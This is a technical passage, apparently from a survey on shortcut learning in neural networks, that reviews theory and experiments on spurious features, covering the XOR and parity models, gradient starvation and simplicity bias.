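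In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar analysed a small case of this kind. Every input has d entries, each +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule: it is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match. Each of these two entries agrees with the label half the time, so a linear model gains nothing from them. The third entry, the spurious feature, agrees with the label with probability 1 − ν. The remaining entries are noise.

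The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, replaces a negative sum with zero and multiplies the result by an output weight. Both layers start from small random weights and train together on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch at every step.

In a very short opening stage, each neuron's spurious weight takes on the sign of its output weight. The two then reinforce each other, because the gradient of each grows with the other, and the spurious weight grows exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses them at this stage, but they have a much weaker start. A neuron's weight on the first entry gets a useful gradient only if the neuron already responds to the second entry, and the part of that gradient that doesn't depend on the XOR weights is smaller than the spurious weight's gradient by a factor of roughly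 √d.

The next stage, in which the majority margins are large, takes up most of training. If m is a typical majority margin, the minority margins are close to −m, and the spurious weight grows in proportion to 1 − ν − σ(m). This equals the linear model's σ(−a) − ν with m in place of a, so it reaches zero at the same log-odds. The majority examples now pull with a strength of only about e^(−m), so a larger spurious component exponentially slows the growth of the XOR weights.

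LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that almost the entire minority stays misclassified, but their main theorem covers only flip rates that shrink faster than 1/ln d. The training it covers is about as long as such a network needs to learn XOR without a spurious feature. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that about d examples, up to powers of ln d, are enough to learn XOR in that case.

However, the theorem describes the network partway through training and leaves open whether it learns XOR later. At that point, the margin m has reached only about ln ln d, and the majority's pull, about 1/ln d, is still larger than the flip rate. The spurious weight is therefore still rising towards the log-odds, as it does early in the linear model's plateau.

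In simulations with 100 inputs and larger fixed flip rates, the spurious weights first rose and then fell, several neurons learned the XOR feature around step 500, and accuracy eventually became perfect on both groups. Some neurons ended up with large XOR weights and the others with large spurious weights. At higher flip rates, more neurons had large XOR weights, but some always had large spurious weights. In a run with ν = 0.1 and ten neurons, however, the XOR weights stayed small.

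### The length of the plateau for one neuron

For a single idealised neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculated when the XOR weight overtakes the spurious one. The neuron's output weight always has the same size as its spurious weight. Let L be the log-odds, ln((1 − ν)/ν). The spurious weight settles at √L, so that its product with the output weight is L. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

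R = 2ν(1 − ν) · L,

and overtakes the spurious weight after a time of about ln(√L/w₀)/R, where w₀ is its size when the plateau begins. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

The factor 2ν(1 − ν) is the average gradient that remained for the robust weights at the linear model's balance point. The factor L, which is absent from the linear model's formula, comes from the output weight, whose square appears in the growth rate. In the linear model, a larger log-odds only lengthens the climb, but here it also speeds it up. The next table compares the formula's result for w₀ = 0.001 with the linear model's result for evenly spread minority examples.

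| Flip rate ν | Growth rate R | Time for the idealised neuron | Time for the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 17 | 2.6d |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 18 | 10.1d |
| 0.04 | 0.24 | 31 | 32.0d |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 84 | 165d |

The times for the two models measure different things, so only the growth down each column is comparable. As ν falls from 0.25 to 0.04, the linear model's time grows twelvefold and the neuron's less than twofold. When the minority is very rare, both times grow roughly as 1/ν, up to logarithmic factors.

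The formula is not valid for weak correlations. At ν = 0.4 it gives a time of 33, longer than at ν = 0.04, because it makes the output weight depend on the spurious weight, which is small when the correlation is weak. In a full network, the XOR feature could increase the output weights by itself. LaBonte and Muthukumar left the dynamics of many neurons at a fixed flip rate as an open problem.

### Features of adjustable complexity

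A parity is the product of several ±1 inputs, and XOR is, up to a sign, the smallest case. Parities of more inputs are harder for a network to learn, and Qiu, Kuang and Goel had earlier used this in *Complexity Matters* to vary the difficulty of both features. The core feature was one parity, and the spurious feature was a parity of fewer, separate inputs. They trained networks with 100 hidden neurons on fresh data and counted the epochs, of 10,000 examples each, until the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. That corresponds to 97.5% accuracy when the majority and minority are equally large.

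Across 30 runs per setting, the time barely depended on the correlation strength p = 1 − ν until p reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Above 0.9, the network also took much longer to finish learning the core feature once it had started. Even at p = 0.99, it eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel suggested that the threshold arises because the spurious feature's gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain correlation, and because neurons that have learned a strong shortcut are harder to change. But a threshold may not be needed to explain the results. In the linear model with evenly spread minority examples, the delay rises smoothly from zero at p = 0.5 to 3.8d at p = 0.8 and 165d at p = 0.99. If a delay like this were added to the long time it already takes to learn a parity, the total would also look flat at first and then steep.

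Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, and even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed training substantially. The gradients at the start of training explain part of this. The first step pushes harder on the inputs of a parity than on irrelevant inputs, and the difference is smaller for longer parities. For a spurious parity of s inputs, a core parity of c inputs and n inputs in total, the spurious difference is larger by a factor of order

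(2p − 1) · n^((c − s)/2)

when n is large. In Chiang's task, the spurious weight initially grows (2p − 1) · d times as fast as a robust weight. The dependence on the correlation is thus the same, but complexity replaces rarity as the robust feature's handicap. At realistic sizes the handicap is milder than the formula suggests. With 21 inputs, s = 4, c = 10 and p = 0.9, the exact coefficients give a factor of about 16, while the formula gives more than 7,000.

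A clear plateau also requires a core feature that the network cannot learn in parts. Qiu, Kuang and Goel tested a second type of feature, the staircase, which is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. A network can learn these terms one after another, so it learns the first terms of the core feature while it is still learning the spurious feature. Accuracy then doesn't plateau at 1 − ν before a separate second phase.

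Methods that find the minority by looking at an early model's errors work well in the linear task, and they also worked for parities. On a hard version of the staircase task, however, the overlap between the examples they picked out and the true minority (intersection divided by union) stayed below 0.5. The optimiser also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that a three-layer network trained on staircase data learned the core feature better, and relied less on the spurious one, with Adam than with plain stochastic gradient descent.

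### The early linear phase

The linear account is most accurate at the start of training, when a wide network behaves almost like a linear model of its inputs. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues used this approximation in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2024) to analyse a two-layer network trained with squared loss. Each of their examples is the sum of a core vector, a spurious vector and random noise.

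They proved that in the first phase, the spurious feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the training time, to the squared length of its vector and to its correlation with the label. For two equally common classes and a single flip rate, that correlation is 1 − 2ν. The core feature's contribution follows the same rule with a correlation of 1. The spurious feature therefore leads when

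(1 − 2ν) · (length of spurious vector)² > (length of core vector)².

This is the condition for minority errors on the scaled four-point dataset, where the squared lengths were 1 and γ². In the XOR task, the core feature has no linear part, so its side of the inequality is zero and the spurious feature leads at any flip rate below one half. This agrees with the first stages of the XOR analysis, which do not require an extreme correlation.

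Yang and colleagues also proved that later in training, after a number of steps proportional to d ln d, the network's output on majority examples depends almost entirely on the spurious feature. The result assumes that the minority is a vanishing share of the data and that the spurious feature has much less noise, relative to its size, than the core feature. The bound on the core feature's contribution is proportional to the ratio of the spurious feature's noise level to the core feature's, so it gives no limit when the core feature has no noise, as in Chiang's task.

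A small image network trained on coloured handwritten digits also relied on the spurious feature early in training. Most digits of each class had the same colour, and up to the second epoch the network's output depended almost only on colour.

### Neurons that keep the shortcut

Once the core feature has overtaken the spurious one, a linear model can still reduce its single spurious weight. A network can instead keep the spurious feature in separate neurons. In the parity experiments of *Complexity Matters*, when p was about 0.6, the spurious feature faded from the network as it learned the core feature. At high p, the neurons encoding the spurious feature kept their weights in both layers through long training, even with a penalty on the weights.

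To explain this, the paper treats the network as two parts that contribute c and s to the margin, so majority examples have margin c + s and minority examples have margin c − s. As c grows without bound, the best s approaches half the log-odds, because the loss is the same as on the four-point dataset. The paper incorrectly gives this limit as zero, but only the shortcut's share of the score goes to zero.

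Qiu, Kuang and Goel looked for the same separation in networks trained on photographs. They used the Waterbirds, CelebA and Domino datasets. Each Domino image stacks an easily recognised image, such as a digit, above a photograph of a vehicle. They retrained only the last layer, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counted the neurons that received substantial weights each time.

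| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Neurons in both sets | Core score with all neurons | Core score without shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 0.834 | 0.779 |
| Domino | 86 | 81 | 5 | 0.804 | 0.800 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 0.814 | 0.792 |

Few neurons were used for both features, and removing them hurt performance only slightly. This helps explain why retraining the last layer on balanced data reduces reliance on a shortcut. In the parity task, the average output weight of the core neurons was 1.6 times that of the spurious neurons before retraining on balanced data and 57 times afterwards. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data raised the ratio only to 3.6.

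The image tests provide less evidence about the length of the delay. On Waterbirds, networks that started from random weights never learned the core feature, while networks pretrained on other photographs learned it and were less sensitive to the strength of the correlation. Pretraining had already given these networks features from which a linear layer could extract the core feature, so they began much closer to the linear case.

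With limited data, a delay can also become a lasting loss of accuracy. In a harder Domino task, the core feature separated cats from dogs and the spurious feature separated trucks from cars, with p = 0.95. The network's final correlation with the core feature was 0.375, compared with 0.70 for a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised the correlation to 0.55.

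### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

One broader explanation of shortcut learning concerns features that a network may never learn. Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" for what happens when a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of a rarer one, much as on the matched coordinates in Chiang's task.

*Gradient Starvation* defines the term more broadly: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a very wide network with a penalty on its weights. The theorem describes the solution that training approaches, not how long training takes.

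The paper's example has two crescent-shaped classes in a plane. When the crescents overlap horizontally, a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When they are shifted slightly so that a nearly straight boundary can separate them, with a margin of only 0.1, the network ignores the vertical coordinate. Longer training, Adam, dropout and a penalty on the weights did not change this.

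No training example in that plane contradicts the favoured feature, unlike in the one-hot task. Starvation can keep a network from using a second feature that would give it a wider margin, but by itself it does not explain a plateau during which the network still makes errors.

*Gradient Starvation* also proposes a remedy that penalises the squared scores instead of the weights. This discourages large margins, much as squared loss does, so a feature that already fits an example has less effect on other features. On CelebA, where blond men make up less than 1% of the training data, the remedy raised accuracy on that group from 40.35% to 83.24%. On coloured digits whose colours changed meaning at test time, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 67.2%. The network still learned the colours, but it was less confident in them, so the digit's shape could outweigh them.

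The "simplicity" in "simplicity bias" refers to the kind of function a feature requires. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. In one dataset, each of the 50 coordinates determines the label perfectly. The first separates the classes with a single threshold. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so a boundary needs four pieces.

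The networks used only the first coordinate. Performance fell to chance when Shah and colleagues replaced its values with those from randomly chosen examples, but barely changed when they scrambled all the other coordinates. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined the bias in general terms and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

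A variant of the dataset more closely matches the setting of the linear plateau. In 10% of the examples, the first coordinate is a random number near zero, unrelated to the label, so that coordinate alone allows at most 95% accuracy. The banded coordinates still allow 100%, but the networks continued to rely on the first coordinate and generalised worse as a result.

These uninformative examples resemble the mixed coordinates in Chiang's task, but they probably pull more weakly. A spurious value near zero gives a small score and so a pull near one half, whereas a full-sized wrong value has a pull of 0.96 at the log-odds for ν = 0.04. The larger difference is in the features themselves. In Chiang's task, both are equally simple linear functions of the input. The robust feature is at a disadvantage only because each of its coordinates appears in few examples, and each of those examples pushes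 the right weight in the right direction. A banded feature, by contrast, may appear in every example and still give the network no useful direction at first.

### Why a network can stay on the plateau

A network's loss, unlike a linear model's loss on separable data, is not convex in its weights and can have zero gradient at points where accuracy is not perfect. The simplest example is a two-layer network with every weight at zero. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so both gradients are zero and training does not change the weights.

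The idealised XOR neuron has another such point on the plateau itself. If its spurious weight is √L and its XOR weight is exactly zero, both gradients vanish and accuracy stays at 1 − ν forever. The neuron is then literally trapped, whereas a linear model can only be slow. Any nonzero XOR weight lets the neuron escape, but a smaller weight takes longer. At ν = 0.04, starting with an XOR weight a million times smaller adds 57 units of time to the original 31. In the linear model, the robust weights can start at zero without this delay.

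Training with random starting weights is very unlikely to begin exactly at one of these points, but ReLU neurons also create flat regions. A neuron whose weighted sum is negative on every example outputs zero, receives no gradient and cannot recover on its own. Under simplifying assumptions, *Complexity Matters* shows that if each of a neuron's spurious weights is larger than all its core weights combined, the average gradient on its core weights is zero. Such a neuron keeps relying on the spurious feature, and a small network may have too few other neurons to learn the core feature.
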